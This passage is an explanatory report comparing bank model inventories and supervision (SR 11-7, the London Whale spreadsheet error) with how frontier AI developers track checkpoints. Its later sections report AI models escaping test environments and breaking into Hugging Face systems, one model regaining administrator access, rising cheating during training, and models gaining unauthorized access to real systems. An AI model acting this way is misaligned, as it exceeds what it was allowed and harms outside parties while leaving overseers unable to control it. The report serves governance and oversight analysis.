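For several years the Federal Reserve could press the largest banks about their models more publicly, by reviewing their capital plans every year alongside its stress tests. Until 2019 it could object to a plan on qualitative grounds, meaning that it distrusted how the bank had made its projections, even if the bank had enough capital. A bank whose plan it rejected needed the Fed's permission to raise its dividend or buy back shares.

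In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan, citing weaknesses in the bank's ability to project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business. It said supervisors had already identified some of the problems and had not seen enough improvement. Investors learned the same day that Citigroup could not go ahead with its planned payouts. This gave the bank a strong reason to quickly fix problems it might have put off for another year if the finding had been private.

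In December 2015, the Federal Reserve issued SR 15-18, a letter on how it expected the largest banks to choose, check and adjust the models behind their capital plans. To meet these expectations, a bank had to know which models fed its loss forecasts, including minor ones that supplied inputs to others. But a list of capital planning models is narrower than a firm-wide inventory, so a bank could satisfy this review and still lose track of its marketing models.

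The Federal Reserve stopped making qualitative objections for most banks in March 2019. Stress tests still affect how much capital a large bank must hold, and so how much it can pay shareholders, but the Federal Reserve calculates the losses in those tests with its own models. Examiners can still criticize a bank's models in private.

### Can a bank break guidance?

A bank can't violate guidance in the legal sense, as the Federal Reserve confirms in its supervision manual. The agencies' 2021 rules on guidance also prohibit criticizing a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, including through matters requiring attention, but they allow examiners to cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct.

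In practice, these two statements limited how examiners could criticize an incomplete inventory. An examiner could write that the bank didn't know which models it relied on, that this was an unsafe way to run it, and that SR 11-7 described a sound alternative. She could not write that the bank had broken SR 11-7. The bank's model risk team would probably have done the same work in response to either criticism.

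In October 2019, GAO also considered whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, after Senator Thom Tillis asked. Under that 1996 law, agencies must send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it. The Federal Reserve had never sent SR 11-7 to Congress.

GAO first asked whether the letter fit the law's definition of a rule. It found that the letter was an agency statement, concerned future conduct, and set out policy, because it described what the Federal Reserve expected from banks. The Federal Reserve replied that such letters don't bind anyone, but GAO answered that this made no difference because Congress had meant the law to cover guidance as well as binding regulations.

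GAO then considered the exceptions, of which only one might plausibly apply, the one for agency procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders. It found that SR 11-7 had a "substantial impact" because it could lead banks to change their internal operations, and the models it covered were central to their business. GAO concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the 1996 law.

The GAO decision left SR 11-7 open to repeal by Congress but didn't make it binding on banks, since a document can be a "rule" that Congress may review without being one that a bank can violate. Brannon and Carey (2024) explain in *The Congressional Review Act* that Congress has treated such a GAO opinion as if the agency had submitted the rule, and that it first overturned an agency action this way in 2018. If Congress had done the same to SR 11-7, the law would also have barred the Federal Reserve from reissuing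 it in substantially the same form. SR 11-7 instead remained in use for another six and a half years.

The OCC's promise in April 2026 not to criticize banks for not following the new guidance mostly repeats the 2021 position. The agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, because a statute gives them that power. So for a bank with a poor inventory, the meaning of "unsafe or unsound" matters more than the wording of the guidance.

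### New limits on examiners

Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice." Many courts have relied on a description that John Horne, a federal regulator of savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966. The OCC and FDIC proposed a narrower definition in October 2025 and adopted it with some changes on 27 August 2026.

| | Horne's description (1966) | Unsafe or unsound practice, since November 2026 | Matter requiring attention, since November 2026 |
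|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to prudent operation | Contrary to prudent operation | Contrary to prudent operation, or a violation of banking law |
| Chance of harm, if the conduct continues | "Possible" | "Likely" | Reasonably expected under current or foreseeable conditions |
| Kind of harm | Abnormal risk, loss or damage | Material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund | The same, except for violations of law |

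The Deposit Insurance Fund pays depositors when a bank fails. Material harm that has already happened also counts under both new standards. The agencies refused to set a percentage for "likely" harm or a size for "material" harm, leaving both to examiners' judgement. For riskier and more complex banks, they set a lower threshold for material harm and said examiners would look at individual business lines.

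The agencies define financial harm as damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. This list covers every CAMELS category except management, where an inventory mostly belongs. The agencies also wrote that examiners should prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

Suppose a bank with $4 billion of capital has left 40 models out of its inventory, including a spreadsheet that adjusts its loan losses. Before these changes, an examiner could have treated the omissions themselves as a problem worth correcting. Now she must first show that an incomplete inventory departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. She might succeed, because the agencies call inventories common industry practice, but they also say that a bank doesn't have to follow best practices to be prudent.

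She then has to show material harm. If the spreadsheet understates losses by $10 million, that is 0.25% of the bank's capital and probably too little. An understatement of $500 million would be 12.5% and would very likely be enough. Supervisors worry most about missing models that nobody has checked, but to show harm she needs to know about the error, and the inventory was supposed to help someone find it.

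A supervisor could combine an incomplete inventory with other weaknesses, such as overdue validations and poor loss forecasts, because the agencies allow several practices to count together. She could also point to their cybersecurity example, in which unsupported operating systems may qualify because attackers often exploit them and the damage can be severe. A bank that doesn't know which model prices its largest portfolio might be in a similar position.

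Supervisors could issue a finding over a credit model that breaks the law even if it causes no material financial harm. The agencies mention the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lending discrimination, as a relevant law. But the OCC and FDIC leave federal consumer finance laws to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

If none of this works, the examiner can make an informal observation, but she can't require a plan or track whether the bank acts on it. If the bank has done nothing by the next examination, she can't upgrade the observation to a matter requiring attention without new facts about the bank or its surroundings.

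Even a formal finding has less force than it used to, because the agencies say that failing to correct one isn't in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To get an order, they have to show that the original conduct was likely to cause material harm, or find another legal ground. A bank could therefore ignore a justified finding about its models without giving the agencies grounds for an order, though its rating might suffer.

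The agencies have also changed how they handle existing findings. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports that the OCC told bank chief executives in February that it was reviewing all outstanding matters requiring attention that hadn't led to enforcement. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026), issued in August, proposes distinguishing substantive violations from technical ones.

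The OCC (2026) published for the first time its examiners' manual on matters requiring attention, so banks and outsiders can now read the instructions, though not the findings.

The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC's rule. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the Fed adopted comparable standards through guidance. The Fed could later change its guidance fairly easily, whereas the OCC and FDIC would need another rulemaking to change their standards.

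### Senator Warren's objection

In February 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and four other senators asked the OCC and FDIC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that examiners would have to wait until harm was evident, when it would often be too late to prevent it (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They worried especially about tail risks, which are unlikely but catastrophic.

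This concern applies well to inventories. If an unlisted model had a 5% chance each year of hiding a $1 billion loss, the average cost would be $50 million a year, many times the cost of keeping the list. But few people would call a 5% chance "likely". The agencies answer that a matter requiring attention needs a lower probability than an order does, and that foreseeable conditions can include outcomes that aren't the most probable. That would help with a risk that an examiner can describe, such as a sharp rise in interest rates, but much less with a model she doesn't know about.

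The senators also argued that Congress attached separate conditions about the size of losses to some penalties, so "unsafe or unsound" presumably doesn't already contain such a condition. This argument has some force, because one penalty applies to a reckless unsafe practice likely to cause "more than a minimal loss", and that test adds little if every unsafe practice already involves material harm. The agencies reply that Congress left the term undefined and that their definition fits the case law. They also dropped individual bankers from the new definition, so the separate loss tests still matter in cases against people. They did this partly because a careless lender at a large bank might never cause enough damage to count, and could then move to a smaller bank and do the same. Harm from one badly run business unit at a very large bank might also be too small to count. The agencies address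 this by lowering the materiality threshold for riskier banks and looking at harm there in more detail, for example by business line.

Both sides cited Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, as evidence. The agencies argued that examiners could have issued a finding in 2022 under the new standard, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable. The senators said the Federal Reserve had identified "foundational shortcomings" in the bank's liquidity management in 2021 but hadn't forced it to fix them in time. They quoted the Federal Reserve's own review, which found that staff felt they needed more evidence than in the past before acting. The case supports the senators somewhat better, since the delay came after examiners had found the problem. But it is an imperfect test of the OCC and FDIC's rule, which doesn't apply to the Federal Reserve, the bank's supervisor.

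The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform makes a similar argument about emerging risks in *AFREF Opposes Trump Administration Efforts to Weaken Bank Supervision* (2025). Some commenters told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies answered that the commenters hadn't demonstrated the link and that the agencies' own supervisory experience contradicted it. The agencies gave no figures for that experience, so neither side has shown whether banks with poor records go on to lose more money.

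The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, mainly because they will have fewer findings to answer. It acknowledges that examiners might identify some risks later, but thinks this is unlikely.

### Was the pressure useful or improper?

Critics of the old system objected to the pressure examiners put on banks. The law firm Hunton complained that agencies were issuing regulations "masquerading" as guidance, without the public comment or cost-benefit analysis that rules require. The American Action Forum (2026), a centre-right policy institute, wrote that matters requiring attention often worked as "de facto mandates". GAO's decision partly supports these critics, because it found that a supposedly optional letter had a substantial impact. So does the OCC's account of small banks that validated every model each year, which the guidance had never required. A bank that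 can't see how examiners treat its competitors may do more than it needs to, to be safe.

The opposite view is that banks kept inventories because examiners insisted on them. The Federal Reserve's own model inventories offer a little evidence for this. Its supervision division intended to follow SR 11-7, but no examiner could send it a matter requiring attention, and in 2015 and 2022 the Fed's inspector general found similar gaps in the inventories. A comparison with examined banks would help, but examination findings are confidential.

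Pressure from examiners probably did more than the text of SR 11-7 to get banks to keep inventories. Critics mainly object to how the agencies applied that pressure. The agencies could have addressed much of this objection by proposing a short, binding rule that large banks must keep a complete list of their models. Banks could have commented on the cost, and courts could have reviewed the rule. Examiners would then have had a clear violation to cite, without having to predict a loss.

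The OCC's "heightened standards" for large banks, which the ABA Banking Journal links to the City National case, fall between guidance and a full rule. They call for a written framework for managing risk but don't include an inventory rule, though an agency could add one. The OCC has instead proposed applying the standards to far fewer banks. It estimated that eight would remain covered, while American Banker's *Warren says OCC rule limits oversight to 5 banks* reports Warren's count of five. Warren objected to the proposal, and to the OCC's dismissal of bank examiners, in a letter of 7 May 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

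## Does listing a model prevent it from causing losses?

Listing a model prevents losses only if someone reads the entry and has the power to act on it. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives after it began measuring the risk of those trades with a faulty new model. The bank's reviewers had examined the model, written down some of its weaknesses and approved it anyway.

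A task force of the bank's managers and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations both investigated the case at length, reporting in January and March 2013 respectively. The task force wasn't fully independent. Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review* that its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched Dimon's view of himself. But the task force was blunt about the model, and the Senate investigators gave much the same account of it.

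### A new way to measure the risk

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank hadn't lent out. One of its portfolios held derivatives whose value depended on whether companies would repay their debts. According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

The bank limited such portfolios partly by their value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed. JPMorgan used a daily figure with 95% confidence, so a VaR of $100 million meant that it expected to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20, but didn't show how much more.

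In mid-January 2012 the office's VaR rose enough to push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Dimon approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Managers expected the breach to end soon because a new model was about to produce a lower VaR. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides, confirms that the bank raised the limit with the new model in mind.

A mathematician in London had built the new model. He reported to a trader there who thought the old model overstated the risk. On 23 January the trader emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation" (Business Insider, *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*). The task force found some evidence that the pressure led the reviewers to hurry, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

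The reviewers compared the model's estimates with actual profits and losses on only some trading days in a two-month period. They also saw that staff ran it by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets, which they called "error prone". They approved it at the end of January on the condition that the office automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether it had. According to the finance magazine CFO, the task force found that the office never automated it and that staff often changed the formulas.

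Neither investigation reproduced an inventory entry for the model, so it is unclear what the bank's list contained. The reviewers' approval had already recorded the most important weakness, so a complete entry would mostly have repeated it. The entry could have helped if it had also given a deadline for the automation and managers had regularly checked for overdue fixes. The 2011 guidance didn't mention progress on fixes, which the OCC added to its suggested inventory items only in 2021.

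The trader's influence over the work would have been harder to spot. An inventory entry would have named the developer, but none of the OCC's 23 items covers whom the developer reports to.

### The error in the spreadsheet

When the new model came into use, the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate subcommittee, but the portfolio was no safer.

Part of the model measured daily movements in certain market rates, including the hazard rate, which reflects how likely investors think a company is to default. Suppose the hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The mathematician meant to divide the change, 0.2, by the average of the two rates, 2.1, which gives a movement of about 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by their sum, 4.2, which gives about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every movement it affected, and smaller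 movements produce a lower VaR.

The task force didn't blame the whole fall in VaR on this formula, although both involve a factor of two. It couldn't establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, and the office had wanted a model that would give lower figures even without the error.

An inventory entry could not have included a warning about the wrong divisor, because nobody knew about it. Someone had to recalculate a few rows independently to find it. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) calls spreadsheet errors a very common problem, so a reviewer who had already described the process as error prone had good reason to check.

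The office had another warning on 10 April, when the portfolio lost about $400 million. A different spreadsheet mistake left that loss out of the day's VaR. Staff noticed and corrected the mistake, but they treated it as a one-off and didn't investigate further.

A written record did eventually help to expose the model. In early May, after the losses had mounted, the bank's head of model risk asked a reviewer to examine software that supplied some of the model's inputs. The reviewer found the software running on a different setting from the one named in the January approval. The difference barely affected VaR, but it led the reviewer to look more closely at the whole model, which the bank soon stopped using. The divisor error came to light afterwards. This episode is probably the case's best argument for keeping records. The record was useful because someone compared it with what was running,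 which the reviewers could have done in February.

On 10 May the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $129 million, not the $67 million it had reported under the new model. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a press report reposted by an advocacy group, counts at least four models for this portfolio between January 2012 and April 2013. Anyone comparing VaR figures from that period would need to know which model produced each one, and an inventory with version numbers and dates could show this.

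### Would a correct figure have stopped the trading?

On the same day in May, the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. In a 2013 order, the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, put the eventual loss at nearly $6 billion. The Senate subcommittee's figure was at least $6.2 billion.

With the old model, the office would have stayed over its VaR limit for much of the first quarter, and its managers would have had to defend this repeatedly. That might have slowed the traders down. But the bank had already raised one limit to accommodate them, and the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's models projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the actual loss. A senior risk officer in the office dismissed the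 result as "garbage".

People would therefore probably have ignored a correct VaR, as they were ignoring other warnings. They did eventually act on one limit. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), the chief investment officer learned on 23 March that the portfolio had breached a limit on losses from a change in credit markets, and she immediately ordered the trading to stop. She had the authority that the model's reviewers lacked or didn't use. By then the positions were so large that the bank couldn't sell them without heavy losses.

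### The orders that followed

JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, records that the bank accepted consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC on 14 January 2013. The OCC criticized how the bank managed model risk, including how it approved the VaR model and put it into use. A committee of the bank's directors recommended that the directors receive more systematic reports on model approvals and significant model risks, and that internal audit hire people who understood risk. Those changes would do more than a longer inventory to help a bank act on weaknesses it already knows about.

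In September 2013 the OCC fined the bank $300 million and the Federal Reserve fined it $200 million. With the fines from the SEC and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the total was about $920 million. The fines also covered failures other than bad model oversight, so the total can't be treated as the penalty for that alone. For example, the SEC found that the group responsible for checking the traders' valuations was ineffective.

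### What a list can do

An inventory is more useful when a known fault affects many decisions. In spring 2022, a coding error caused the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks. A lender whose inventory showed which models used the score could find the applications from those weeks and reconsider them. It is unclear how lenders actually traced the Equifax scores, and good public accounts of a bank using its inventory this way are hard to find.

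| Task | What the list contributes | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a model | Its existence and the name of its owner | Someone who looks for models that owners haven't reported |
| Restricting a model | Permitted uses and deadlines for fixes | Control staff who can make a profitable team stop using it |
| Retiring a model | The teams and other models that still rely on it | A tested replacement |
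| Adding up shared dependencies | All the models that use one data source | Someone who estimates the combined damage if the source is wrong |

JPMorgan had the first of these but fell short on the second, because the reviewers set a condition and let the traders carry on without meeting it.

### What researchers have found

No study isolates the effect of an inventory on losses. Such a study would be difficult because inventories are confidential, large model failures are rare, and US supervisors introduced the inventory together with guidance on validation and controls.

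The closest evidence concerns models that supervisors knew very well. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German banks that in 2007 began using their own models to set capital for loans. The banks needed their supervisor's approval and moved loans onto the models in stages, which made it possible to compare these loans with those still under the older, simpler rules. The banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the models defaulted more often, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

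Every one of those models was on a supervisor's list. Even after listing and approval, the banks still had an incentive to estimate risk low, because a lower estimate let them hold less capital. The JPMorgan traders had a similar incentive. But the study compares two ways of setting capital, not banks with good and poor inventories, so it can't show that lists are useless.

Other research is more encouraging about giving risk managers authority. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored US banking companies on the strength and independence of their risk managers, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Cautious companies may simply hire stronger risk managers, so the managers may not explain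 the whole difference. The data also end in 2010, before SR 11-7.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks of similar size that got different amounts of attention from supervisors. This is possible because the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, and a bank near the top in one district might be the same size as a middling bank in another. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and didn't grow more slowly. Supervisors look at much more than models, though, so this supports close supervision in general rather than model inventories in particular.

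### Failures that never happened

Defenders of inventories can reply that an inventory's successes go unreported. If an auditor finds an unlisted spreadsheet and a validator corrects it, the bank avoids a loss and nobody writes a report about it. JPMorgan's case is famous because the controls failed, and any control would look bad if judged only by its famous failures.

This is a good reason not to conclude from one disaster that inventories don't work, but it isn't evidence that they do, since a useless inventory would also leave no record of prevented losses. The benefit needed to justify an inventory is fairly small. At the earlier estimate of about $700,000 a year for 175 models, it would pay for itself if it prevented one $7 million loss every ten years.

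Banks could gather evidence by logging each time an inventory entry led someone to stop, restrict or correct a model, and estimating what the error would have cost. The staff who keep the inventory would be tempted to overstate its benefits, so auditors would need to check a sample of the log.

Researchers could also use the FDIC's 2017 decision to apply the guidance generally to banks with at least $1 billion in assets. They could compare how accurately banks just above and just below that threshold forecast their loan losses before and after the change. Even a clear difference would reflect all of the guidance, including validation, so researchers still would not know how much the model inventory contributed.

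## What do frontier AI developers record about their checkpoints?

Outsiders can't tell whether any frontier AI developer keeps a complete, firm-wide list of its checkpoints, as the 2011 guidance asked banks to do for their models. Developers publish a lot about the models they release, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also described a few that they use only internally, but companies may record much more than they disclose. Engineers need some record of their checkpoints to load the right one, and many teams use software that logs each training run, but these records may not be combined in one place.

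### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

The main public document about an AI model is its model card, sometimes called a system card. Companies usually publish it when they release the model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A model that never leaves the company therefore usually has no card.

Anthropic's cards identify models by product name, and according to the Mythos Preview card, most of its results come from the final snapshot. The day after publishing that card, Anthropic corrected two typos in model names and removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview that came from Claude Opus 4.6. Attributing a safety test result to the wrong model could do harm, though this mistake did not.

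Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which can cover models it hasn't released. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules on their scope and timing, and a new report appears every three to six months. The February edition, *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on which models are relevant to the risk of sabotage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report's conclusion about automated research applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the end of February, Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview, which was more capable, so that conclusion didn't cover the strongest model in use.

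Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in a separate risk report and removed some text from the public version to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping people misuse its models. It made the full text available to its technical staff and promised it to some outside reviewers.

The August edition covers two unreleased models, which Anthropic calls Model 1 and Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and not expected to be widely used even inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff use it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The edition came out on 14 August but describes the situation as of 15 July, so it would not include a checkpoint that staff started using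 in late July.

Anthropic told Axios that it trains and tests "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. The two labels in its risk report therefore cover only a few of its internal models. That is reasonable because a risk report should concentrate on the models that could do the most harm, as a bank does with its high-risk tier. But it is unclear how Anthropic decides which versions to include, or whether "Model 2" means one checkpoint or several.

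OpenAI's disclosures came after a security incident. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began reinforcement learning on several new research models in May and June 2026 and didn't plan to release any of them. OpenAI refers to the main model involved in the incident as "Internal Model 1", a label it created for the public account. It also mentions a second internal model but gives it no label.

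It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI makes a named person accountable for each checkpoint, as a bank does with a model owner. Anthropic says that its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports since April 2026, but overseeing a report is different from being responsible for a model. It is also unclear what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI record, though this doesn't mean that they record less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

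In August 2026, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorized container, the closed environment in which it runs. In a letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply didn't address the question. Anthropic may have known the number and kept it private, or it may have been unable to count, for example because its logs don't link each action to a particular model. Outsiders can't tell from the reply whether the count was not disclosed or not done.

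### Two results for one model name

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published results for two checkpoints with the same name. In April 2026, AISI had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It couldn't finish a second simulation, which focused on industrial systems.

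AISI then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second simulation before. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new release.

With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the jump from 3 to 6 successes could be partly luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The result on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

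Interpreting these numbers requires knowing which checkpoint produced them. If one checkpoint had made all 20 attempts, it would make sense to combine them into a single success rate of 45% (9 of 20). Because two checkpoints made them, a combined rate would describe neither. The choice of checkpoint also changes how the model compares with its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which equals the older Mythos Preview checkpoint's success rate and is half the newer one's.

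AISI identified the checkpoints only as earlier and newer, so readers can't tell whether either was the version that Anthropic's staff used in February or the final snapshot in the system card. Nor can they tell which one Anthropic's partners were using in April. If the partners had the newer one, AISI's first result understated what the model they were using could do.

This is a problem for any system of periodic checks. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that SR 11-7 assumed, mostly implicitly, that a validated model would produce stable results until its next review. The mortgage formula in the earlier example did, because it changed only when Ana Ruiz changed it, but Mythos Preview improved within weeks under the same name. A bank following SR 11-7 would have had to decide whether the new checkpoint was a material change, and it would be hard to call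 it immaterial if it might be twice as likely to complete a cyberattack.

### What a registry would have told investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion.

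A checkpoint registry would probably not have helped much up to that point. A security alert had prompted OpenAI's investigation, and staff made the connection by comparing stolen login details and an account name with what Hugging Face had found. The registry would have been more useful in the following days, when OpenAI had to work out what else to shut down. The table compares what OpenAI disclosed in its technical report with the registry entries that could have provided the same information.

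| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | Useful registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which version was it? | A research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | An identifier for the exact files |
| Who could use it? | A small number of staff, for internal research | Owner and permitted users |
| What safeguards did it have? | None of the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products | Safeguards for each use |
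| Which models are related to it? | A family of checkpoints, and some derivative models | Parent and descendants |
| Where are the copies? | OpenAI moved the family to restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations | Storage locations |

OpenAI took several attempts to shut the model down. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on models in its family had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, though it is unclear what was still running by then. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which staff had since found and which had received little traffic.

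OpenAI didn't explain why that checkpoint turned up late. The company's records may have omitted it or marked it as inactive, or perhaps nobody compared the records with what was running. Banks can also lose track of spreadsheets they rarely open. But OpenAI found and stopped derivative models within five days of connecting its models to the intrusion, so it could evidently trace at least some related models.

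Tracing a checkpoint's descendants matters because they can inherit bad habits as well as skills. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat became more frequent during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. If another model was trained from a checkpoint saved late in that run, it might have inherited the tendency. A registry that recorded each model's parent checkpoint would show which models to test first.

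A similar question arises about Astra, which OpenAI released in September. During the response to the incident, a different internal model from the same family used leftover material from the incident to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stressed that this model was distinct from Astra because it had different post-training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. That may well be a good reason not to expect the same conduct from Astra, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing when the two models separated and how much post-training they shared.

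The descriptions also changed. In July, OpenAI described the second model in the incident as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol and as pre-release, according to Axios. In August, it described Internal Model 1 as similar in scale to Sol and never intended for release. These are probably the same model, since a model can be more capable without being larger, and "pre-release" may only have meant unreleased. A fixed identifier would let readers confirm this.

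Independent investigators couldn't settle these questions either. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The search for related checkpoints began a week later.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, first reported on 30 July, in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An outside test environment had given them internet access by mistake. One of the models was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). thezvi writes that Anthropic found the cases only when it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the models had unintended internet access in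 141,006 runs. If that figure is right, nobody could have reviewed the runs by hand, and investigators would have needed logs that recorded the checkpoint and test environment for each run.

A list of checkpoints would also miss problems that depend on how people reach a model. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms through which outside workers gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A registry with one entry per model, marked "filters on", would have been right for the product but wrong for the feedback platforms. Following the OCC's suggestion that banks list their uses of AI as well as their models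 would work better, provided that someone checked each use.

### Proposals for a fuller record

Before these incidents, Stix and colleagues had warned in 2025 that outsiders knew very little about how companies organize internal deployment, and that commercial and strategic incentives could quickly increase the number of systems used only internally. They wanted to start a discussion about governing such systems, and they pointed out that some existing rules could in theory be read to cover them.

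*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report on the risks of the models they use internally. Such a report would explain why the company considers a model safe enough for its staff to use. It could leave out dozens of less important checkpoints, so it would complement a registry rather than replace it.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that governments keep national registries of frontier models. A developer would have to register a model before deploying it to the public. The entry would include:

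- the developer's details and whether anyone can download the model
- its size, its architecture, and the computing power used to train and retrain it
- the amount, type and source of its training data
- what it is for, how it performed in tests, and how the developer protects and monitors it.

Only officials would see the registry's entries. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. Developers that didn't comply could lose those customers and be fined a percentage of their yearly revenue.

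This design would have missed Internal Model 1. OpenAI never deployed the model to the public, so the company wouldn't have had to register it, and the threat of losing customers has no effect when a model has no customers. EU rules on reporting serious incidents also apply only once a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. President Biden's 2023 order on AI came closer to covering such models. It asked developers to report training that was planned or under way, though only above a threshold that no model had reached when McKernon and colleagues wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

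Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further in one respect. The Next Web reports that he has called for companies to publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. The public could then see how an incident unfolded, but it is hard to decide what else to shut down from a trace that doesn't identify the checkpoint.

Some researchers start from bank model risk management, but they write about financial firms that use AI, not the companies that train it. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) applies SR 11-7 to language models. Its testing framework asks a bank's validators to examine whether the bank trains a pretrained model further and how it writes prompts, the instructions given to the model. These details would be useful in a checkpoint registry too, because teams with identical weights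 can get very different behaviour from different prompts. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes a four-layer framework, and one layer monitors models for drift between reviews.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* adopts SR 11-7's principle that firms can't eliminate model risk and have to manage it throughout a model's life, which for a developer would include the months before release. The paper also assumes that the harm from a model's errors falls on the institution that relies on it. But in July, much of the harm from errors by OpenAI's models fell on Hugging Face, so a developer may have less reason than a bank to keep good records unless someone requires it to.

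### Objections about secrecy and burden

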